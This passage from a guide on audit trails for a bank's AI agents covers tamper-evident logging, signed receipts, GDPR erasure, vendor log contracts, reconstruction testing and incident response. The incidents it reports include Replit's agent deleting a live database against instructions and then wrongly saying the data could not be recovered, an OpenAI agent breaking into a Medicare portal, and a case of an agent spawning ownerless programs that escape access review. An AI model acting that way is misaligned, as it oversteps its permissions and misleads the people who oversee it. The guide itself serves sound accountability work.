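An administrator who can edit log entry e5 can also rebuild the hash tree and produce a new root, so someone outside her control has to hold the old root. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people, so anyone who holds roots should compare them with the roots other people hold.

The holder could be the bank's external auditor, a time-stamping company or a transparency service, which runs a log that others can check. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an IETF standard, compares registering a statement with such a service to having it notarised. The service adds the signed statement to its log and returns a receipt, which anyone with the service's public key can check offline. The standard was written for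 software supply chains, but an individual draft at the IETF applies it to agents' actions.

*Agent Authenticator* spreads the hashes more widely by attaching the latest one to every call. Under that design, the email company would have received a hash covering the $240 credit five seconds after the ledger posted it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues recorded their roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. They estimated from measured usage and assumed prices that recording one root for every 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They recommend a public blockchain for organisations that have not agreed in advance on whom to trust, and consider a hash chain with storage that cannot be rewritten sufficient for internal audit. A bank already has an external auditor and a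 regulator, so it can probably do without a blockchain.

When the bank lodges a root matters as much as who holds it. If the bank lodges one only at midnight, an administrator has more than five hours to alter the 18:36 credit undetected, whereas with hourly roots she would have 24 minutes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system needs little computing time. It took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. At 250,000 events a day, that is 12 seconds of processing. The system caught every edit, deletion, reordering and alternative history they tried, with no false alarms. They tested a prototype on one computer, mostly with simulated events, so a bank's figures would probably differ.

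These measures work only if somebody checks the records. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log isn't tamper-evident if its operator knows nobody will audit an event. The bank should have someone outside the team that runs the store recalculate the roots on a schedule and compare them with the lodged copies.

### False and missing events

A hash proves that an event hasn't changed since the store hashed it, but not that the event was true when written or that every event was recorded.

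Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the log kept by a coding agent's software, then made the software omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28 runs, without detecting either kind of change. In a separate test, 20 people looked for skilful alterations in 115 records, with three readers for each record. By majority, they spotted 37% of the alterations.

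A second record, kept by something outside the agent's software, worked far better. Dai and colleagues logged the software's traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. They then compared the two records, treating entries missing from the agent's log as omissions and entries found only there as inventions. Using rules fixed before the runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about invented or rewritten entries on 84 unaltered records. The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the result may not carry over exactly to a bank's agents.

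The disputes agent's records already have several independent writers, because the ledger, the authorization server and the email service each keep a log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains what such records can settle. Suppose the bank tells an examiner that a person approved every provisional credit above $200 in November. A single $240 credit in the ledger refutes the claim if the approval log is complete and has no matching entry. Confirming the claim is much harder, because the bank would have to show that no credit can bypass the ledger's log and then match every large credit to an approval.

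### Receipts from the receiving system

Where another company carries out the action, the bank can ask for a signed receipt. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a scheme in which the service that receives an agent's call records what it observed and encrypts the record so that only the agent's owner can read it. The service then signs the result with its own key and publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company that runs it has the service's key, so neither can forge a receipt.

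For the $240 dispute, the email company could sign a receipt for the message at 18:36:21. The receipt would include the time, the outcome and a hash of the message, but not the text. The bank would still have to keep the email, and the receipt would then prove that the bank's copy matched the one the company had processed.

Creating a receipt took Figuera's software about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28, excluding the time to reach a public log. Each receipt was 467 bytes. The cost is therefore no obstacle, but the design has other weaknesses:

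- An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt.
- A service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a false one.
- The operator of the public log can return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten will pass every check.
- Services have little reason to take part, and Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero.

A bank can overcome the last of these by requiring receipts in its contracts. Receipts from its own ledger are weaker evidence to an outsider, because the bank holds the signing key. They are still useful inside the bank when different people control the ledger and the agent.

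### Personal data in a permanent record

Making a log harder to alter also makes it harder to remove information that should never have been recorded. For example, a customer might explain that she was at a clinic on the day of the disputed charge, and the agent's platform would send that sentence to the language model with the rest of the case. A tool call might also include an access token that still works.

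The bank should strip out passwords and tokens before it hashes the event, because removing them later would break the hash chain. It can record a token's identifier instead. The bank can't rely on automatic filters to remove other private information, because although they are good at finding card numbers, they often fail to recognise that a sentence is about somebody's health.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that shared trace identifiers threaten privacy because outside services can use them to link a person's activities and work out how a workflow is structured. They suggest giving each service a different identifier, or replacing the details at the company's boundary with a code that only the company can look up.

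Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to erase their data. A German bank running the disputes agent could refuse while a law required it to keep the records or while it needed them for a legal claim, but it would eventually have to delete them. It can prepare for this by separating the content from the proof:

1. The bank encrypts the content of each case, such as the exchanges with the model, under a random key used only for that case.
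2. The permanent log contains the event's basic fields and a hash of the content.
3. When the retention period ends, the bank destroys the content and the key.
4. It adds an event to the log to record the deletion.

The old hashes stay in place, so the rest of the log still verifies. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses much the same procedure.

Destroying a key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies on backup tapes that would take weeks to find, unless the same backup contains a spare key. Erasure can also fail if the key can be recreated. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate each event's key from a master key for the whole batch, so anyone with the master key can recreate a destroyed key. Their design is convenient for audits, since an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can receive just three keys. But it makes erasing one customer's data harder, which is why the first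 step above uses a random key for each case.

A hash alone can also reveal the data it is meant to hide. If the bank hashed a ten-digit account number, somebody could find it by hashing all ten billion possibilities, which takes an ordinary computer minutes. To prevent this, the bank adds a long random value, called a salt, to the content before hashing it. The bank stores the salt with the content and destroys both together.

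The basic fields are still a problem, because "p.nowak" and "account ending 8830" are personal data. The bank could use code numbers in the log and keep the names in a separate table that it can delete. It could also start a new tree each day and delete the whole day's events once their longest retention period has passed. If some events must be kept longer than others, Crosby and Wallach's design lets the bank delete the expired ones and prove that it deleted nothing else.

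### Where data protection authorities leave doubt

It isn't clear whether a bank that destroys the key but keeps the hash and the encrypted content has erased the data in the legal sense. Bindschaedler and colleagues offer key destruction as a practical measure but decline to say it satisfies the GDPR.

The closest official guidance concerns blockchains, where the same difficulty is more severe. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, published its final *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July. In the 2025 draft, the board advised against storing personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles, as heise online's *Right to erasure* reported. According to PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines*, the board accepted salted or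 keyed hashes in the draft as a way to reduce the risk. It also warned that even perfect encryption "will be overtaken by time" if the data stay on the blockchain indefinitely.

In *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the law firm Slaughter and May criticises the final guidelines for still not explaining when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous. The question became harder in 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v Single Resolution Board* that coded data may be personal for one organisation but not for another that can't identify the people it describes. The EDPB's separate guidelines on anonymisation were still in draft in August, according to Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026).

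The usual way to correct an audit trail is to add a new entry and leave the wrong one visible. But Slaughter and May note that the EDPB now accepts that a person's right to correction may sometimes require erasing the original entry, without explaining what this means in practice.

Until the authorities say more, a European bank should treat encrypted content and hashes of personal data as personal data, and set a date for deleting them. The root is much less of a concern because it is a single hash computed from 250,000 events, and the outside holder can't learn anything about a customer from it.

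### Keeping old records readable

An intact record is useless if no one can read it. If the bank loses the encryption key to the $240 case in 2027, it can prove that it once held an exchange with the model but can't read it. Keys therefore need backups stored apart from the content, and the same deletion dates as the content.

Hashes also depend on the exact bytes. If a new database stores "240.00" as "240.0" or puts the fields in a different order, the meaning is the same but the hash no longer matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a format that allows only one way to write each event. A bank that can't adopt such a format should keep the original bytes alongside any converted copy.

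A signature may also fail to verify after its expiry date even though the signed item is still valid, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. The bank should keep the old public keys, proof of when each was in use, and the definitions of its field names for as long as it keeps the events.

### Records that a vendor holds

If the disputes agent ran on a vendor's servers, the vendor would hold the log of tool calls and perhaps the exchanges with the language model, but the bank would still have to explain the agent's actions to its regulator.

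A vendor's copy can be valuable because the bank can't alter it. Dai and colleagues retrieved one model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their own log byte for byte. They found each copy by the identifier the provider had assigned to the call, so a bank should record those identifiers. Other providers may not keep copies, or may keep them only briefly.

Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to ask who writes each record and whether the buyer, or an auditor the buyer appoints, can obtain it. If a vendor advertises "tamper-proof logs", the buyer should ask which record the agent doesn't write.

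The vendor can also alter its own copy. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes signed checkpoints, each containing a session identifier, the number of records so far and a hash of them all. If the customer keeps the latest checkpoint, it can detect any change the vendor makes to the records covered. A bank could ask for a new checkpoint every day.

The end of the contract is the most dangerous time. Suppose the contract ends on 30 June 2027 and the vendor deletes customers' data 30 days later. The bank needs its evidence about the provisional credit until 17 November 2028, almost 16 months after the deletion. A request for "all logs" in the last week might produce a spreadsheet with half the fields and no hashes. The bank should settle these terms before it signs:

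- **Export.** The vendor sends new events to the bank every day, in their original bytes, with the hashes, signatures and field definitions.
- **Access.** The bank, its auditor and its regulator can obtain any record within a fixed time, for example two business days.
- **Holds.** The vendor suspends deletion when the bank tells it about an investigation or a lawsuit.
- **Subcontractors.** The same terms bind any company that the vendor uses to run the model or store the logs.
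- **Ending.** The vendor keeps everything until the bank has checked the final export against the last checkpoint, then deletes its copy and confirms this in writing.

The GDPR already requires part of the last term. If a vendor handles personal data on the bank's behalf, the contract must require it to delete or return the data when the service ends, whichever the bank chooses. The GDPR doesn't require the vendor to return the data in a form that anyone can verify.

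Daily export is the most important of these terms because it still helps if the vendor goes bankrupt or refuses to cooperate. A vendor may object that its logs reveal how its product works. The bank can accept the vendor's reasoning steps in encrypted form, with a third party holding the key, but it should insist on readable records of every action that affected its customers or money.

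## Testing the trail and using it after an incident

A bank can give its agents identities, link the logs from its different systems and protect those logs from tampering, but still discover during a lawsuit that nobody can use them to work out what an agent did. It is better to find this out earlier by asking an outsider to reconstruct some ordinary actions from the logs.

### The reconstruction test

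1. List actions from the systems where they took effect, such as credits in the ledger, messages in the email service and changes to customers' details.
2. Pick some of them at random, including old ones.
3. Give each action to a tester outside the team that runs the agent, with no more detail than a customer or examiner would have. For example: "$240.00, account ending 8830, 10 November 2026".
4. Let the tester search the records but not ask the agent's team for help.
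5. Allow a fixed time, such as an hour, to answer the six questions about the action, from which agent took it to who answers for it.
6. Count any missing, wrong or guessed answer as a failure, and find out which record caused it.

The list of actions to sample must not come from the agent's own log, because that log omits any action the agent failed to record. A list from the ledger will include credits that employees and other programs posted. Testers should keep these, because if they can't tell whether an agent posted a credit, the trail has a fault. With the shared ledger account, they would probably find this fault within the first few tests.

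Some of the sampled actions should be nearly as old as the retention period, because records can be lost or become unreadable over time. In one of the invented cases in ISACA's article, an agent starts hundreds of small programs, each with its own identity and no owner, which disappear before the company's access-review tools can act. A test the next morning might still find traces of them. Bank records deteriorate more slowly, for instance when somebody overwrites a row in the mapping table or deletes an encryption key too early.

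If the agent issued 40 credits by mistake in an evening, reconstructing them at an hour each would take one person a full working week.

The tester should grade the trail, not the agent. If the records show that the $240 credit needed approval and never received it, the trail passes, even though the agent broke a rule. In another of ISACA's cases, auditors ask why a service account had extra access for 30 minutes. They find a log entry showing that the permission was raised to complete a task, but no ticket and no human approver. This trail fails because nobody can tell who allowed the access.

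Testers can also be confidently wrong. To catch this, the bank can run a few cases through the agent on dummy accounts, keep a separate record of what happened, and mix these cases into the sample.

### Reconciling the ledger with the trail

A sample can easily miss a handful of unrecorded actions, so the bank should also compare every ledger entry with the trail. Suppose the ledger has 900 provisional credits for November. The result might look like this:

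| Result | Number | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit matches one event | 884 | Nothing is missing at this level |
| Employee posted the credit by hand | 11 | The staff log should cover it |
| Credit has no matching event | 3 | Some program moved money without a record |
| Two credits share one idempotency key | 2 | The ledger paid the same credit twice |
| Event has no matching credit | 6 | The attempt failed, or the event is false |

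The first four rows add up to the 900 credits. The last row comes from searching in the other direction, from the trail to the ledger.

The bank has to compare the ledger's balances with records written by other systems. Using the ledger's own events would mostly test the ledger against itself, so the bank should use entries from the agent's platform and the authorization server. It should match records by the ledger's reference number, not by amount and time. Comparing only totals is also risky, since a missing event and a false one can cancel out.

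### How many actions to test

Small losses of identity add up along a chain. Suppose a task has four hand-offs and each preserves the names of the agent and its principal 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the share of chains that arrive whole is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

About seven of 40 disputes would have a broken chain. For 95% of chains to be unbroken, each hand-off would have to work about 98.7% of the time.

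Software failures often aren't independent, because one badly configured system may affect the same kind of case at every hand-off. With a 5% failure rate at each of four hand-offs, 95% of chains would survive if the same tasks failed each time, but only 80% would if no task failed twice. Assuming independence gives about 81%, which is close to the worst case.

A problem this large is easy to find. If only 81% of chains are whole, a sample of ten actions has about an 87% chance of including at least one broken one. Rarer failures need larger samples. If a share *p* of actions can't be reconstructed, the chance that *n* random actions all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, at 95% confidence:

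| Actions tested, all reconstructed | Failure rate is below about | Chance of a clean sample if 1% of actions really fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 59 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick estimate. A single failure weakens the result considerably, because the bank would then need 473 tests with no other failure to claim a rate below 1%. Even 1% may be too high for a bank that handles 10,000 cases a day, because it could leave 100 cases a day that nobody can explain.

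These bounds apply only to the mix of actions in the sample. If one credit in 50 is above $200, a sample of 300 will contain about six of these large credits, and six clean results show only that fewer than about 39% of large credits fail. Large credits carry the most risk, so the bank should sample them separately. It should also draw new samples when the agent's version changes, since results for version 4.1 may not hold for version 4.2.

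### What organisations report about themselves

Surveys of managers suggest that many organisations would do badly on such a test, but the surveys record opinions, and companies that sell related products paid for most of them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cited a 28% figure from a survey whose wording was looser than the paper suggested. The Cloud Security Alliance counted organisations that could reliably trace an agent's actions "to a human or system" across all their environments. An organisation that could trace a fraud check only to svc-fraud-02, and not to a human sponsor, might reasonably have counted itself among the 28%. The same survey found that 21% kept a real-time registry of their agents. Olden (2026), writing for Strata Identity, adds that 84% doubted they could pass a compliance audit of agents' behaviour or access controls. Strata commissioned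 the survey and sells identity software.

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) takes its headline from a second survey, in which the figure was 68%. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that these organisations could not "very clearly" tell the two apart, so the 68% may include some that can do it fairly well. The survey also found that 43% of organisations relied on shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31% said that agents sometimes worked under a person's identity. These two results are more useful because a security manager can look up such arrangements. The survey's sponsor was Aembit, another seller of identity software (Baron, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, 2026).

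Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud, surveyed 300 enterprise leaders in February 2026. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 49% of organisations could audit every agent action and 70% let agents act without a person's sign-off.

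The surveys' sponsors benefit when the problem looks large, and wording such as "all environments", "very clearly" and "very confident" makes it look larger. But a manager who has never tried to trace an action may overrate the organisation's ability to do it. The surveys are reasonable evidence that the gap is common, but not of its size. A bank would learn more about its own position from ten reconstructions than from any of these surveys.

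### Finding the step that went wrong

An investigator with a complete trail still has to find the mistake in it, and a long task may have hundreds of events. Researchers have tested whether language models can find these mistakes.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the first well-known benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to find the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Labelling was hard even for human experts, three of whom spent about 84 hours in total and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in naming the right agent and 14.2% in naming the right step.

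Newer methods do much better on the same failures. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first uses a language model to map how each step used earlier results, then traces suspicious steps backwards and forwards. In one case, an agent retrieved a ranking of films, another agent left one of them out of a comparison, and the final answer was five instead of six. DeFA correctly traced the error to the comparison rather than to the retrieval or the final answer. Its best accuracy was 72.3% for identifying the responsible agent and 52.7% for identifying the faulty step.

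When the same model read the whole log at once, it found the exact step of the error only 17.9% of the time, but it came within three steps in 68.5% of cases, compared with 71.7% for DeFA. This simple method may be enough for an investigator who mainly needs to know where to start reading.

Some recent scores are far higher, but they were measured on errors that researchers planted. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program on labelled failures to rank log entries by their wording. It found 90.9% of planted errors, but only 27.1% of the errors in 218 failures that arose naturally.

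*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) explains part of the difference. In one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, was correct 99.7% of the time. Models trained on those logs scored almost 100%, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. Models without that training scored 56% to 59% but lost at most 9 points. A bank that buys a diagnostic tool should therefore ask how the tool performs on natural failures, preferably the bank's own.

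Fuller records also make it easier to identify the agent and step responsible for a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested the same method with full records and with only each agent's outputs. Full records, which included each agent's inputs and the system's configuration, raised accuracy from 54% to 66% for the agent and from 17% to 30% for the step. Chen, Wang and colleagues also judged that developers couldn't reliably diagnose at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone. This is the most useful of these results for someone designing a trail, because it supports keeping the inputs and the agent's version for every action. Rerunning the agent from a suspect step raised step accuracy only slightly further, to 33%.

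A tool can name the right agent without correctly diagnosing the failure. In one test in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a model named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%. A typical task had about six agents, so the model could often name the right one even when it had misidentified the error.

Researchers also disagree about whether each of these failures has a single correct cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that models scored badly because benchmarks assumed one cause per failure, when several are often defensible. The benchmarks' own definitions support this. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, the invention is the cause under Zhang and colleagues' definition. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the cause is the checker's mistake, because the task could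 still have succeeded until that point.

The $240 credit has the same ambiguity. The agent posted it without approval, and the ledger accepted it. If the bank relied on the ledger to refuse such credits, one definition leads to Okafor, the agent's owner, and the other to the financial controller. A bank should look for and fix both errors.

These experiments mostly tested models weaker than the best available in late 2026, on tasks such as web research and coding rather than payments. A language model's diagnosis is useful for choosing which events to read first, but it isn't reliable enough to determine which employee or vendor is to blame.

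### Three incidents

Salesloft Drift is a chat agent that companies use to assess sales leads. Hundreds of them had given it access tokens for their customer records at Salesforce. From 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens to copy data from more than 700 organisations, according to Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*. Drift's credentials were revoked on 20 August, but Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, didn't hear about it until 23 August.

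The stolen tokens were valid, so the logs recorded the thieves' requests under Drift's name. Investigators had to identify those requests by other signs, such as unusual network addresses and large downloads. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and had to replace them. It apologised to its customers and accepted responsibility for its choice of tools, even though the theft had begun at a supplier.

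Kolhe, who works on agent products at the identity company Okta, argues that companies should share revocation signals in real time. Such signals could have closed the three-day gap before Cloudflare learned of the theft. They wouldn't have helped during the previous twelve days, because nobody had yet revoked anything.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes without permission.

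Lemkin published screenshots of the chat, which showed his instruction and the agent's admission that it had ignored him. The agent also wrote that it had panicked and that the data couldn't be recovered, but Lemkin then recovered it with Replit's rollback feature. The chat was therefore good evidence of what Lemkin had asked for, but not of the state of the database.

The screenshots did not show why an agent working on unfinished software had permission to delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones.

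**The Australian Medicare portal, June 2026.** Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what followed, from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
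| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |

The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. The public learned of it later in September, when the government disclosed that the agent had accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

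Weeks later, OpenAI could still tell from its records which files the agent had read. The company told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, but it was reporting on its own agent. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. Either the portal's own records didn't show the breach, or nobody was checking them.

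OpenAI, not the agent, answered for the breach. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Kwon told the inquiry that the company's response "fell short". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, but now thought it better to inform people even with partial information. In October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law.

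Looking for problems afterwards can be expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on its wider search for similar incidents. It was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, roughly 5,000 times what the large bank in the storage estimate would keep over seven years.

### The order of work after an incident

Suppose a customer calls the bank at 18:40 on Thursday 12 November 2026 about a $95 credit for a charge she never disputed. The disputes agent has credited her account instead of another customer's, and it is still working through the evening's list.

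1. **Preserve the records.** The operations desk saves the state of the running agent, including its current exchange with the language model, and suspends deletion in every log. It asks vendors to do the same. Saving must take seconds, because ten minutes of copying would give the agent time for another 40 disputes. The best arrangement is an off switch that saves the agent's state automatically before it disables the agent. If the bank has no such switch, it should disable the agent's credentials first, which leaves the logs intact. It shouldn't delete or reinstall anything.

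2. **Cut off the agent.** The desk disables AG-0117 everywhere it has access, and the disputes team takes over the queue. If a vendor runs the agent, the bank should also block the vendor's access at its own end, without waiting for the vendor to act. Nobody should install a hurried fix, since Knight Capital's technicians made their losses worse by changing servers that were working. Speed matters more than it would with an employee's mistake. Organisations in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance took hours or even days to detect and respond to incidents involving agents.

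3. **Reconstruct what happened.** The investigator starts in the ledger, with every credit that version 4.1 has posted since it went into service on 2 November. At 40 disputes an evening, that is about 300 credits. The quickest check is to compare the account on each credit with the account on the case. This establishes which customers the error affected, which is more urgent than why it happened. The investigator's notes should separate what the records establish from what somebody has inferred, and list what nobody knows yet.

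4. **Notify the people affected and the authorities.** This often has to begin before the reconstruction is complete. Under the GDPR, an organisation generally has 72 hours to report a personal-data breach to the authority after becoming aware of it. US banks have had to report serious computer-security incidents to their regulator within 36 hours since 2022, though a few misdirected credits would hardly qualify. The agent's email may have told a stranger about another customer's dispute, so the bank's lawyers also need to check state privacy laws. A first notice can say what the bank doesn't know. It should go to a named person who confirms receipt, because OpenAI's email to Services Australia went to an inbox for tips from the public and waited almost 36 hours.

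5. **Correct the customers' records.** The bank takes the $95 back from the wrong account with an explanation and credits the right one. If the second customer reported the charge on 2 November, the bank still has only until 17 November to do this or finish its investigation. It should make both corrections as new ledger entries. It also has to correct what the mistake touched elsewhere, such as interest, overdraft fees and any note about fraud on the wrong customer's file.

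6. **Reassign ownership where the incident exposed a gap.** Perhaps nobody was responsible for checking that the account on a credit matched the account on the case. The bank then names an owner for that check and adds the change to the inventory with its date. If Okafor lacked the time or authority to prevent the error, the bank gives her both or appoints somebody who has them. Okafor, or her replacement, and the financial controller then agree on a restart, after the corrected version has passed a fresh reconstruction test.
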